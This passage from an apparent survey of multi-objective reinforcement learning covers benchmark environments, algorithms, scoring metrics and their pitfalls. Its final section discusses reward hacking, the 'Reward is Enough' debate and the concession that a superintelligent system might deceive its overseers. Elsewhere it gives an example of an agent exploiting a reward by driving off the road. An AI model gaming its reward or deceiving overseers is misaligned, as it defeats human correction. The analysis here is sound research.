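$$w\,r_{\text{speed}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{energy}} = w\,v - (1-w)\sum_i a_i^2 + r_{\text{alive}} + (1-w)\,C.$$

Putting the alive bonus in every objective makes sense because the bonus then counts exactly once, whatever the weight. But $C$ counts in proportion to the weight on energy, so a user who raises that weight also raises the reward for staying upright, probably without meaning to.

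### The MO-Gymnasium library

Felten and colleagues wrote MO-Gymnasium because researchers kept testing algorithms on private versions of the same tasks, and small differences in a task can change the results a lot. It copies Gymnasium's interface, in which a program resets the environment, then repeatedly passes in an action and gets back an observation, a reward and a signal indicating whether the episode is over. The only real difference is that MO-Gymnasium returns the reward as a vector.

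Each environment has a version number, which the developers raise whenever they make a change that could affect results, such as the new cost scale in version 5 of the half-cheetah.

Wrappers, small pieces of code that sit between the agent and the environment, modify one feature at a time. LinearReward multiplies the rewards by fixed weights and adds them up, so any single-reward algorithm can train on the task. MONormalizeReward rescales one objective. Once it has rescaled the half-cheetah's effort, giving effort a weight of 0.1 in LinearReward no longer produces the standard task.

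For some environments, the function `pareto_front()` returns the true Pareto front, which researchers can compare with an algorithm's results. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024) show that the developers added it in March 2023 for Deep Sea Treasure, Minecart and Resource Gathering, and soon afterwards added a known front for Fruit Tree. In August 2023 they corrected how the library computed the front for the deterministic Minecart, so a "known" front can be wrong if the code behind it contains an error.

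As of August 2026, the latest release of MO-Gymnasium was 1.3.1, from October 2024. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium Documentation* lists 25 environments: eight gridworlds, four classic control problems, seven MuJoCo robots and six others. Three of the 25 are versions of Deep Sea Treasure and three are versions of Minecart, so there are somewhat fewer than 25 distinct tasks.

### What the tasks test

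The table gives the reward vectors that Felten and colleagues list for five of the environments.

| Task | What the agent observes | What it controls | Rewards at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Position on an 11 × 11 grid | Four directions | Value of any treasure found; −1 |
| Minecart | 7 numbers | Turn left or right, accelerate, brake, mine, wait | First ore delivered; second ore delivered; minus fuel |
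| Water reservoir | Amount of water stored | Amount released that day | Minus upstream flooding; minus water shortage |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3 torques | Speed; height; minus squared torques |
| Half-cheetah | 17 numbers | 6 torques | Speed; minus squared torques |

In Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues introduced in 2011, the agent steers a submarine that can take a nearby treasure or spend longer reaching a better one. The trade-off is very simple and its Pareto front is known exactly, so a researcher can check whether an algorithm has found every point on it. An algorithm that fails has a basic fault, but success is only weak evidence that it can handle harder tasks.

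The task also has a "concave" version, in which algorithms that rely on weighted sums miss some of the optimal trade-offs. Suppose there are three treasures, worth 1 after 1 step, 3 after 5 steps and 10 after 9 steps. None dominates another. But the first and last average 5.5 after 5 steps, which beats the middle treasure, so under any weights at least one of them has a higher weighted sum than the middle one. An algorithm that only maximises weighted sums will therefore never choose the middle treasure.

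Minecart adds chance and delay. Each mine yields random amounts of two ores, and the agent gets credit only when the cart is back at its base. The cart has limited room, so one ore displaces the other. Fuel costs something at every step:

$$r_{\text{fuel}} = -0.005 - 0.025\,[\text{accelerating}] - 0.05\,[\text{mining}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the agent is doing that and 0 otherwise. A 60-step trip with 20 accelerations and 5 turns of mining costs 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.05. The agent pays this throughout the trip and collects its ore at the end, which makes early training hard: until the cart first gets home with a load, every reward is a loss, and the cheapest behaviour is to sit still.

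The water reservoir has the most natural conflict between objectives of the five tasks. Keeping the water low leaves room for heavy rain but less to supply in a drought. Users can switch on two more objectives, limiting hydroelectric shortage and limiting downstream flooding. The flooding objective makes releasing water risky too, because water released to protect land above the dam flows to the land below.

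The robot tasks test whether a method still works when the agent has to coordinate several joints and the true Pareto front is unknown. Without it, researchers have to compare algorithms with one another or with a front built from the best known results.

Two of the other environments are interesting because of how their rewards can go wrong. In Breakable Bottles, which Vamplew and colleagues designed in 2021 for research on agents that avoid side effects, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and has a 10 percent chance at each step of dropping one. It gets −1 for each step, 25 for each bottle delivered, and a third reward of $f(s')-f(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step and $f$ is −1 if there are dropped bottles and 0 if not. Added up over an episode of $T$ steps, the third reward collapses:

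$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)\bigr) = f(s_T)-f(s_0) = f(s_T).$$

The total is −1 whether the agent dropped one bottle or several, so after the first drop, this objective gives it no reason to be careful with the rest.

The other is MO-Highway, in which a car has separate rewards for speed, for keeping to the right-hand lane and for not crashing. All three rewards are zero when the car is off the road. The crash reward is never positive, so an agent that maximizes only that reward can get the best possible score by driving off the road.

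### Whether there is a trade-off at all

A task can return five rewards and still involve no trade-off if one policy is best on all of them. For there to be a trade-off, the objectives have to conflict within the range of behaviour that agents can reach. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) included a check for this in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC, a standard single-objective algorithm, on a combined reward, alongside eight multi-objective algorithms. If SAC's one policy had scored about as well as the other algorithms' whole sets of policies, the objectives would have been too closely correlated to make a useful test.

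Scale matters as well, because many algorithms explore a front by trying weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first section's example, the sprint and the trot have speeds of 10 and 8 and efforts of 5 and 2. They tie when the weight on effort is 0.4, so the sprint wins for 40 percent of the weights and the trot for 60. If effort is recorded in units a hundred times larger, the figures become 0.05 and 0.02, the tie moves to 0.985, and the sprint wins for all but 1.5 percent of the weights. The robot's options haven't changed, but an algorithm that tries twenty evenly spread weights may well never find the trot. *A distributional view on multi-objective policy optimization* (2020) notes that scale also causes difficulty for users, who struggle to put numbers on preferences between objectives in different units, and proposes a way to state those preferences that doesn't depend on scale.

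Discounting can remove a trade-off too. Suppose one treasure is worth 10 and takes 5 steps to reach, and another is worth 11 and takes 15. Without discounting, neither dominates. With a discount factor of 0.99, and the first step counted in full, the near treasure is worth

$$10\times 0.99^{4} \approx 9.61, \qquad\text{and the far one}\qquad 11\times 0.99^{14} \approx 9.56.$$

With discounting, the far treasure is worth less than the near one and still takes longer to reach, so it is no longer on the Pareto front. A researcher who trains with discounting but scores against an undiscounted front would penalize the algorithm for missing that treasure, even though the algorithm was right under the return it was trained on.

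### More robots, faster

Training a set of policies takes far longer than training one, and multi-objective researchers were late to use the graphics processors (GPUs) that let others simulate thousands of robots at once. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds five of the robot tasks (cheetah, walker, ant, hopper and humanoid) to run in parallel on GPUs. It also introduces MORLAX, an algorithm that trains one network to produce a policy for any reward weights the user chooses.

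They timed MORLAX against two earlier algorithms on the same desktop computer. They scored results by hypervolume, the size of the region between a fixed reference point and a set of results. For each task, they took the lowest final hypervolume among the three algorithms and measured how long each algorithm needed to reach it. MORLAX was 26 to 271 times as fast as HYPER-MORL, which runs its simulations on CPUs, and up to 19 times as fast as AMOR, which already used a GPU. AMOR was faster on the cheetah task, taking 54 seconds to MORLAX's 144.

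The 271-fold speedup is for the humanoid, and it somewhat overstates MORLAX's advantage. The target on that task was HYPER-MORL's final result, which was less than a seventh of what MORLAX eventually reached. MORLAX passed the target in 92 seconds but took 31 minutes to reach its own best result. HYPER-MORL took seven hours to reach its much lower best, so the gain is still very large. Hardware explains only part of the gain. On the cheetah, MORLAX simulated about 23 times as many steps per second as HYPER-MORL but reached the target 34 times as fast, and Janwani and colleagues credit the rest to changes in the algorithm.

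The suite also has designers list which reward terms belong to each objective and name any shared bonuses separately as "shared objectives". The software adds these to every entry of the reward vector, according to the documentation page *module moplayground.envs.generic.mobase*.

Scores from different suites are not comparable, even when the robots have the same name. The best humanoid hypervolume is about 51 million in Hu and Luo's experiments and 5.45 million in MO-Playground, which compared three algorithms. For the half-cheetah, these two suites agree at about 5.8 million, but Felten and colleagues' plots for MO-Gymnasium's version show tens of thousands. Different constants, reference points, episode lengths or discounting could each produce such gaps.

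The most ambitious task is a simulation of BRUCE, a real humanoid robot, with six objectives: following the commanded motion of the body, following the planned motion of the joints, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. MORLAX approximated the front in 2 hours and 11 minutes. Swinging the arms and keeping them rigid conflict by definition, but other objectives conflict less than one might expect. In the examples that Janwani and colleagues show, the policy that swings its arms walks faster and uses energy more efficiently than the one with rigid arms. A designer who assumed that arm movement wastes energy and penalized it in a single reward would have missed this.

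Janwani and colleagues point out that someone still has to write down the objectives, and that qualities such as natural movement are hard to express as a formula. Their algorithm also relies on weighted sums, so it would miss the middle treasure in the concave example.

### Changing the environment

In all of these suites, an agent normally trains and is scored in the same environment. MORL-Generalization, a benchmark by Teoh and colleagues, tests whether a set of policies still offers good trade-offs when the environment changes. It has six tasks: a lunar lander, three MuJoCo robots (hopper, half-cheetah and humanoid), a grid with lava, and Super Mario Bros. Each task has many variants. The hopper, for example, may have a slippery floor, unbalanced body masses or loose joints. The variant changes at random after every training episode, and each variant has its own Pareto front.

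Their main score compares the front that an agent achieves in a variant with the best front known for that variant:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H_{\text{agent}}}{H_{\text{best}}}.$$

$H_{\text{agent}}$ and $H_{\text{best}}$ are the hypervolumes of the two fronts after rescaling each objective so that its lowest value on the best front is 0 and its highest is 1. This puts easy and hard variants on the same scale, on which a perfect generalist would score 1, so the researchers can combine their results. Where the true front isn't known, they can instead use the best results of specialist agents, each trained in a single variant.

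| Task | Best algorithm's score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| Lava grid | 0.37 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

These figures average the middle half of the runs, with five seeds per algorithm. They are low, but the metric is also harsh. A policy that falls below the best front's lowest value on even one objective adds nothing to the hypervolume, however good it is on the others. A score of 0.07 therefore doesn't mean that the agent plays Mario 7 percent as well as a specialist. In the lava grid, however, Teoh and colleagues examined the agents' paths and found that the specialist took the best routes, while the generalist wandered more or less at random and happened to cross the goals.

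More surprisingly, several of the multi-objective algorithms beat SAC on the hopper, even when scored on the reward that SAC had trained on. This seems to be because they learned a set of policies that moved in different ways, while SAC learned one way of moving for every floor. On the normal floor, the best policy in the set leaned forward to cover more ground. On the slippery floor, the best policy stayed upright because it gave more weight to torso height, which the standard reward ignores.

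For each variant, the researchers chose the best policy from the multi-objective set after seeing the scores, and gave SAC an equal number of tries. The comparison still favors the set, because its policies differed by design, while SAC's tries were repeats of one policy and differed only by chance. A robot on an unfamiliar floor would need some way of knowing which policy to use. The experiment does show that the set contained a better policy than SAC's, and that training on one fixed sum had not produced it.

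### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, agents can't experiment, even in a simulator, and have to learn from records of what others did. Felten and colleagues describe D4MORL, which Zhu, Dang and Grover introduced in 2023, as a collection of datasets for testing multi-objective algorithms in this setting.

Learning from fixed data raises a difficulty similar to the one with base policies. If every driver in the dataset drove fast, the data contain little evidence about what a gentle, economical style would achieve, and an algorithm asked for that style has to extrapolate. Recording the rewards as a vector at least lets a researcher apply new weights to old data without collecting it again, which would not be possible if the dataset stored only the weighted sum.

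## Finding and scoring the best trade-offs

When a task returns a separate reward for each objective, an algorithm has to find a set of policies that balance the objectives in different ways. Researchers then have to score the whole set, since no single return measures its quality. The quality of a set depends on how the user will choose a policy from it.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Most algorithms assume that the user will choose by a weighted sum, $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v$. This is linear scalarization, the simplest kind of scalarization function (or utility function) $u$, which turns a vector of returns into one number. The convex coverage set contains the results that are best for at least one choice of non-negative weights, so it is all that a user who chooses this way needs.

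Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 1), (1, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights of $w$ and $1-w$ on the two objectives, they score $1+9w$, $10-9w$ and 4. The better of the first two always scores at least 5.5, so (4, 4) is not optimal for any weights and is not in the convex coverage set.

This may not be much of a loss if the user can mix policies. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the lopsided policies gives an average return of (5.5, 5.5), which dominates (4, 4). *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses the more general result that, in a discounted task with finitely many states and actions, the average returns of all policies, including random ones, form a convex shape with flat sides. So (4, 4) stays on the front only if the user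 rules out random policies or cares about more than average returns.

Weighted sums can miss balanced policies even when the front has no dents. At equal weights, the two lopsided policies and every mixture of them tie at 5.5. At any other weights, one of the lopsided policies has the highest score. An algorithm that maximizes the weighted sum therefore need not return a balanced mixture. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Haoye Lu and colleagues that linear weights can reach any point on the front. This is true in the sense that every mixture is at least tied for the highest score at some weights. But when Kubo and colleagues tried 100 weight vectors on a problem with four states and two actions, linear scalarization found only the corners.

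### Average returns and single episodes

Suppose the objectives are crates of food and crates of water that a drone brings to a remote camp, and each ration takes one crate of both. The utility of a flight is then the smaller of the two numbers. If $\mathbf G$ is the return vector of one flight, and the drone brings (10, 1) or (1, 10) with equal probability, there are two ways to work out its utility:

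$$u(\mathbb E[\mathbf G])=\min(5.5,\,5.5)=5.5, \qquad \mathbb E[u(\mathbf G)]=\tfrac12\min(10,1)+\tfrac12\min(1,10)=1.$$

The utility of the average return is the right measure if the camp can store supplies between flights. If everything spoils before the next flight, the right measure is the average utility per episode, and the coin toss gives the camp only one ration each time. A drone that always brings (4, 4) provides four rations in either case, which is worse than the coin toss for the camp with storage and four times as good for the camp without.

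Felten and colleagues call these measures the scalarized expected return and the expected scalarized return. With a linear utility they are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With any other utility, the designer has to decide which one the user cares about. For many tasks, users presumably care about the per-episode measure. For example, a policy can have a reasonable average insulin dose while giving half its patients too much and half too little.

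Software for non-linear utilities was scarce in 2023, when Felten and colleagues published MORL-Baselines, a library of algorithms for MO-Gymnasium. Seven of the ten entries in their list of algorithms assume a linear utility. The other three work only with discrete actions, so they could not control the half-cheetah, whose torques are continuous.

### Training a set of policies

The simplest method trains one policy per weight vector. The designer picks weights, trains an ordinary single-objective algorithm on the weighted reward, records the return on each objective, and repeats the process with new weights. Optimistic linear support, one of the methods in MORL-Baselines, chooses new weights at which policies found so far tie. In the example, the lopsided policies tie at equal weights. If training with those weights finds no policy that scores above 5.5, the convex coverage set is complete.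 MORL/D, a 2024 method, makes repeated training more efficient by sharing recorded experience among the policies.

PGMORL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with their robot tasks, evolves a population of policies:

1. Start several random policies, give each one different weights, and train them for a while with PPO.
2. Predict, from the results so far, how further training under various weights would change each policy's returns.
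3. Select the combinations of policy and weights that should improve the front most, and train them.
4. Add the new policies to the population, keep a record of every policy that no other dominates, and go back to step 2.

Hu and Luo argue that the predictions can be inaccurate and can leave the population stuck in a local optimum. Their own algorithm, PA2D-MORL, calculates a direction instead. Each objective has a gradient, $\nabla_\theta J_i$, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise that return fastest. The algorithm looks for the weights $\alpha_i$ that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

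$$\min_{\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\ \Bigl\lVert\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla_\theta J_i\Bigr\rVert^2.$$

A small step along the shortest combination of the gradients improves every objective, unless that combination has zero length. For example, a network with two parameters might have gradients of (3, −1) and (−1, 1) for its two returns. Equal weights give a step in the direction (1, 0), which raises the first return at a rate of 3 and lowers the second at a rate of 1. The shortest combination has weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and points in the direction (0.2, 0.4), which raises both returns at a rate of 0.2.

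In each generation, PA2D-MORL divides the space of returns into sectors, randomly picks one of the best policies in each sector, and trains it in this way. After a third of the training, it uses half of its updates to fill the widest gaps in the front by training the policies on either side of each gap towards each other.

A third family of methods trains one network that takes the weights on the objectives as an input alongside the state. Each training episode uses new, randomly drawn weights. After training, the user can enter any weights and get a policy immediately. The main danger is that the network learns the same behavior for all weights.

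*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to objectives that cancel each other out during training. In its continuous control tests, the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy, and the paper's algorithm, D3PO, applies that limit to each objective separately before weighting and adding the results. The order matters only because of the limit and the rescaling of each objective. D3PO also has a term that pushes the network to behave more differently the further apart two weight vectors are. Removing either feature shrank the whole front on the humanoid task to a single point.

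Chen and colleagues give the network a summary of the reward function instead of the weights. Their algorithm, MORL-FB, learns a description $\mathbf B(s,a)$ of each state and action, and summarises a reward function $R$ as

$$\mathbf z_R=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathbf B(s,a)\,R(s,a)\bigr],$$

averaged over recorded experience. Because any reward function has such a summary, the user can add an objective after training. They trained the network on a hopper with two objectives, and it then coped with versions that had three and four without further training.

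### Starting from specialists

People often discover that they want a trade-off only after they have trained a policy for one purpose. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, start from this situation. Their method, MAPEX, needs a specialist policy for each objective, the specialists' recorded experience, and their critics, which are networks that predict returns. It builds a front as follows:

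1. Pick a gap between two neighbouring policies on the current front, with wider gaps more likely to be chosen.
2. Take the midpoint of the two policies' returns, and use its coordinates as target weights $w_k$, rescaled to form a vector of length 1.
3. Draw recorded experience from each specialist in proportion to the target weights.
4. For each recorded action $a$, estimate how much better it is than the new policy's own choice, with one critic $Q_k$ for each objective:
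$$A_{\text{mixed}}(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\bigl[Q_k(s,a)-Q_k(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s))\bigr].$$
5. Train the new policy to imitate the recorded actions, with a weight that grows exponentially with $A_{\text{mixed}}$ up to a cap.

The target weights are only a rough guide. Between policies at (10, 1) and (8, 5), the midpoint is (9, 3), so the first objective gets three times the weight of the second. But the two policies have equal weighted sums when the first objective gets twice the weight, and a search using weighted sums would look for a compromise near that ratio. The two rules give the same weights in general only if the front is an arc centred on the origin.

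Once the specialists are trained, MAPEX needs very little further simulation. On the hopper, it took about 100 simulated steps to reach scores that took a competing method, MOPDERL, roughly 100,000 steps from the same specialists. That is 0.1 percent as many steps, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 0.001 percent. The count appears to exclude the test runs that determine where each new policy lies on the front.

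MAPEX can't produce behaviour missing from the specialists' records. It also assumes that good compromises lie somewhere between the specialists. Thakar and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail if, for example, one humanoid specialist walks and the other crawls.

### Reaching the non-convex parts

None of these methods specifically searches for a policy like (4, 4), because they all train on weighted sums. PGMORL, PA2D-MORL and MAPEX would keep such a policy if they found it, since they discard only dominated ones. Hu and Luo add that gap-filling can lead a policy into a concave part of the front. A single network trained on linear weights doesn't keep a record of the policies found during training, and no choice of weights gives (4, 4) the highest score.

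A different utility function can select it. The Tchebycheff utility measures how far a result falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf I$, and counts only the worst shortfall:

$$u(\mathbf v)=-\max_i\, w_i\,(I_i-v_i).$$

With an ideal point of (10, 10) and equal weights, the lopsided policies both score −4.5 and (4, 4) scores −3, so the balanced policy wins. Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version,

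$$u(\mathbf v)=-\tau\log\sum_i\exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(I_i-v_i)}{\tau}\right),$$

which approaches the first formula as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. For finite tasks with random policies allowed, they prove that each choice of positive weights has exactly one best return vector and that every point on the front is best for some weights. They also prove that the best point moves gradually as the weights change, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. A user who turns the dial a little therefore gets a slightly different trade-off, whereas linear weights can jump from one corner to another.

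They also ran their methods on the concave version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which weighted sums miss some of the treasures. Over eight seeds, their CMDPI algorithm averaged a hypervolume of about 8,300, compared with 2,000 for linear scalarization. C-MORL, which collects separate policies, reached 6,700. PCSAC, which has the same smooth utility as CMDPI but a simpler update rule, reached only 180, so a suitable utility function evidently isn't enough if the training fails.

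Pareto Conditioned Networks, one of the three non-linear entries in MORL-Baselines, instead let the user enter the desired return on each objective, so the user can ask for (4, 4) directly. The method is meant for deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result.

### Hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity

With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle from the reference point to its returns, and the hypervolume is the total area covered. From (0, 0), the policies at (10, 1) and (1, 10) each cover an area of 10 and overlap in an area of 1, so together they cover 19. A policy at (4, 4) covers 16, of which the others already cover 7. Adding it raises the hypervolume by almost half, to 28, even though it would not rank first under any weighted sum of the objectives.

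Expected utility is the average score that a user with randomly drawn weights gets from the best policy in the set:

$$\text{EU}=\mathbb E_{\mathbf w}\Bigl[\max_{\mathbf v}\ \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v\Bigr].$$

If all weights are equally likely, the two lopsided policies have an expected utility of 7.75, and adding (4, 4) doesn't change it. Expected utility is a better measure than hypervolume if users judge policies by a weighted sum of the objectives, because hypervolume also counts policies that such users would never pick.

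The main argument for hypervolume, as *LEMUR* (2026) puts it, is that it always gives a higher score to a set that dominates another. Expected utility lacks this property, since it would stay at 7.75 if (4, 4) improved to (5, 5).

Some papers define expected utility differently for a network that takes weights as input. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the score of the policy the network produces for each set of weights, rather than the score of the best policy in the set. A network that wrongly produced (1, 10) for users who cared mainly about the first objective and (10, 1) for the rest would still have a hypervolume of 19. Its expected utility would be 7.75 by the first definition but only 3.25 by the second, which is the average utility its users would get.

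Sparsity measures the gaps between policies, and lower is better. Felten and colleagues define it for $n$ policies as

$$S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(L_j(i+1)-L_j(i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $L_j$ lists the policies' returns on objective $j$ in order. The two lopsided policies have a sparsity of 162, and adding (4, 4) brings it down to 45. But a set that contained only (4, 4) and (5, 3) would have a sparsity of 2, although it offers hardly any choice. With a single policy the formula divides by zero, and some papers then report a sparsity of 0, which looks like a perfect score. *LEMUR* therefore recommends reading sparsity only together with hypervolume.

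The formula also varies between papers. Thakar and colleagues use the average straight-line distance between neighbours. *MOCHA* (2026), which applies multi-objective learning to the joint design of robots and their controllers, measures how much the distance to the nearest neighbour varies. With only two policies those distances are always equal, so any set of two would get a perfect score.

### Reference points and units

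The choice of reference point can decide which set wins. Compare the two lopsided policies with a single policy at (6, 6):

| Reference point | (10, 1) and (1, 10) | (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 19 | 36 |
| (−10, −10) | 319 | 256 |

A distant reference point favours extreme policies, because a high return on one objective then adds a long strip of area even if the other return is poor. A close reference point can reduce their hypervolume to zero, as (1, 1) does for the lopsided policies.

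Papers choose the reference point in different ways. Felten and colleagues suggest an estimate of the worst possible return on each objective, and *MOCHA* uses zero. Kubo and colleagues use the worst return on each objective that any method produced at any point in any run. This treats all the methods alike, but one disastrous run by one method can shift the reference point for all of them and perhaps change their ranking.

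Changing the units of an objective multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, provided the reference point is converted too. Expected utility needs no reference point, but it is more sensitive to units because rescaling one objective changes which policy scores highest for many of the weights, as with the sprint and the trot.

Hypervolume also exaggerates differences when there are many objectives, because it multiplies values across objectives. In a building-control task with nine objectives, D3PO's hypervolume was 22 percent higher than C-MORL's. An improvement of 2.2 percent on each objective, measured from the reference point, would be enough to produce that gap. The difference in expected utility was 1.7 percent.

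### Comparisons on simulated robots

The 2023 MORL-Baselines experiments were the first broad comparison to use shared software. Over ten runs of each algorithm on the half-cheetah and the two-objective hopper, GPI-LS and GPI-PD had the best hypervolume and expected utility. These two algorithms combine the policies they have learned and choose which weights to train on next. PGMORL and CAPQL had lower sparsity.

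The algorithms were not compared under equal conditions, though. On the half-cheetah, PGMORL trained for 5 million steps, GPI-PD for 100,000 and the others for 200,000, because some algorithms need many steps that each take little computation, while others need few steps that each take a lot. Felten and colleagues did not tune the algorithms exhaustively and called the results a proof of concept. Several of these researchers had also developed the GPI algorithms.

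Later studies are more careful about equal budgets:

| Study | Simulated robot tasks | Training steps | Highest hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Luo | 7 | Eight policies in parallel for every method | PA2D-MORL on all 7 |
| Ambadkar and colleagues | 5 | 5 million | D3PO on all 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 | 3 million | MORL-FB best or close to best on all 6 |
| Kubo and colleagues | 8 | 2 million, or 500,000 with a learned simulator | PCSAC, tied with COLA on average rank at 2 million |
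| Thakar and colleagues | 5 | 4 million (2 million for the swimmer) | MORL/D on 3, MOPDERL on 2 |

In the first four of these studies, the researchers' own method scored best or close to best. Some margins are large. On the two-objective ant, D3PO had a hypervolume of 288,000 and the next best method had 117,000. Other margins are negligible. On the half-cheetah, PA2D-MORL had 5.787 million and PGMORL had 5.782 million, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 million over six runs.

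Within a study, the methods are mostly tested on the same tasks with the same budgets, but they are not always tuned equally. Chen and colleagues tuned every method, while Thakar and colleagues adjusted MAPEX for each robot and left the rival methods on their default settings. Both studies used five seeds. Despite the tuning, MAPEX never had the best hypervolume, and it had the worst sparsity on all five robots. Thakar and colleagues call its fronts comparable to the others, which is fair for the hopper, where it beat MOPDERL, but generous for the walker, where it scored 3.1 million and MORL/D scored 6.5 million.

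Results from different studies are very inconsistent. MORL/D had the highest hypervolume on the hopper in Thakar and colleagues' experiments and the lowest in Ambadkar and colleagues'. On the humanoid, PGMORL came within 13 percent of the best method in Hu and Luo's tests, but its hypervolume was practically zero in Ambadkar and colleagues' tests, which means that hardly any of its policies beat the reference point on every objective. Differences between versions of the tasks make the scores incomparable and may also change the rankings.

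Ambadkar and colleagues report that the original PGMORL and C-MORL papers ran six to eight simulations in parallel but counted the steps of only one, so the true number of training steps was six to eight times the stated number.

Kubo and colleagues ran the clearest test of a single change, using eight tasks and eight seeds. They compared two versions of the same algorithm, one with linear weights and one, PCSAC, with the smooth Tchebycheff utility. Both versions learn a simulator from experience and do much of their training in it. PCSAC had the higher hypervolume on six tasks, though some of these gains were smaller than the spread between runs. It also beat every method without a learned simulator on six tasks, using a quarter of the real training steps but more computation per step. GPI-PD, one of the winners in 2023, came last of the three methods with learned simulators on all eight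 tasks.

The biggest gain was on the swimmer, where the smooth utility raised the hypervolume from 288,000 to 667,000 and the expected utility from 28 to 75. Trade-offs that weighted sums can't select may explain part of the rise in hypervolume, but they add nothing to expected utility. The smooth utility must therefore also have helped the algorithm find better policies of the kind that a weighted sum would choose.

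## What separate objectives can and cannot do against reward hacking

With a set of policies to choose from, a user can wait until after training to choose a trade-off. Some researchers also regard separate objectives as a safety measure, because designers don't have to fix the trade-off in a formula that they may get wrong. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) pointed out that ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI systems all require decisions that weigh several potentially conflicting factors.

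### Whether one number is enough

The question became a public dispute in 2021, when Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton published *Reward is Enough*. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward expressed as a single number. They wrote that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that solutions to special cases such as multi-objective learning don't usually generalise. In one example, an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation.

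Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles several rewards also handles one. Weighted sums can't select policies in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and a single number can't represent a lexicographic preference, in which any gain on the first objective outranks every gain on the second. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can also adapt almost at once when priorities change. The pebble collector reminded them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

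In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues don't expect designers to specify rewards correctly, "especially not in one go". They propose a cycle in which an algorithm computes policies for many possible preferences, the system runs one of them, and an overseer reviews the outcome and then switches policy or revises the objectives. Separate rewards would help the overseer see which objective had suffered. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether such a cycle catches reward hacking. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers.

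### What a single reward can't express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out what a single reward leaves out. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, like every $R(s,a)$ so far. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies and ask whether some reward function produces returns in the same order. If the ranking is based on the returns from several rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$, they prove that a single reward can reproduce it only if a weighted sum can:

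$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a).$$

No single reward can reproduce the ranking of a user who judges policies by the lower of their returns on two objectives. Under that ranking, policies with returns of (10, 1) and (1, 10) tie, because the lower return is 1 for each. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives (5.5, 5.5) on average, which ranks higher. But under any single reward, the coin toss earns the average of the two policies' returns, so if the policies tie with each other, the coin toss ties with them too.

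The theorem also shows that no single reward can express lexicographic preferences, or objectives such as "minimise cost, provided that health stays above a threshold", except in degenerate cases. A second theorem, on attitudes to risk, shows that for discount factors of at least 0.5, rescaling a reward's return and adding a constant are the only transformations that preserve how it orders possible histories. No reward function can therefore represent the usual risk-averse utilities at those discount factors. Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what remains possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer can write a reward for this in one known environment, but no single reward expresses it in every environment.

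These results have limited relevance to reward hacking. If the designer only needs one particular policy to be the best, some reward function will make it so, as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate adopt a stricter standard, that a reward should also rank the other policies correctly, because agents seldom find the best one. But even by that standard, one number is enough for the traffic, epidemic and insulin benchmarks, because the experimenters defined each true reward as one number. Agents hack these tasks because they train on the wrong number. Separate objectives could only help there by making mistakes in the reward easier to avoid or correct.

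### Wrong weights

Separate objectives help most with misweighting. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the measured features, with no negative weights, a complete convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for the true reward, so the designer doesn't need to know the weights in advance.

In the earlier example, jerky driving scored higher than smooth driving because the proxy gave acceleration too little weight. A designer who sees the commute time and acceleration of both policies can pick the smooth one. Choosing this way is easier than deciding how many seconds a unit of acceleration is worth, but a designer who cares too little about passengers' comfort will still pick the jerky one.

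The computed set has to contain the wanted policy, however, and existing algorithms often miss parts of the front, especially its dents.

### Missing and badly measured objectives

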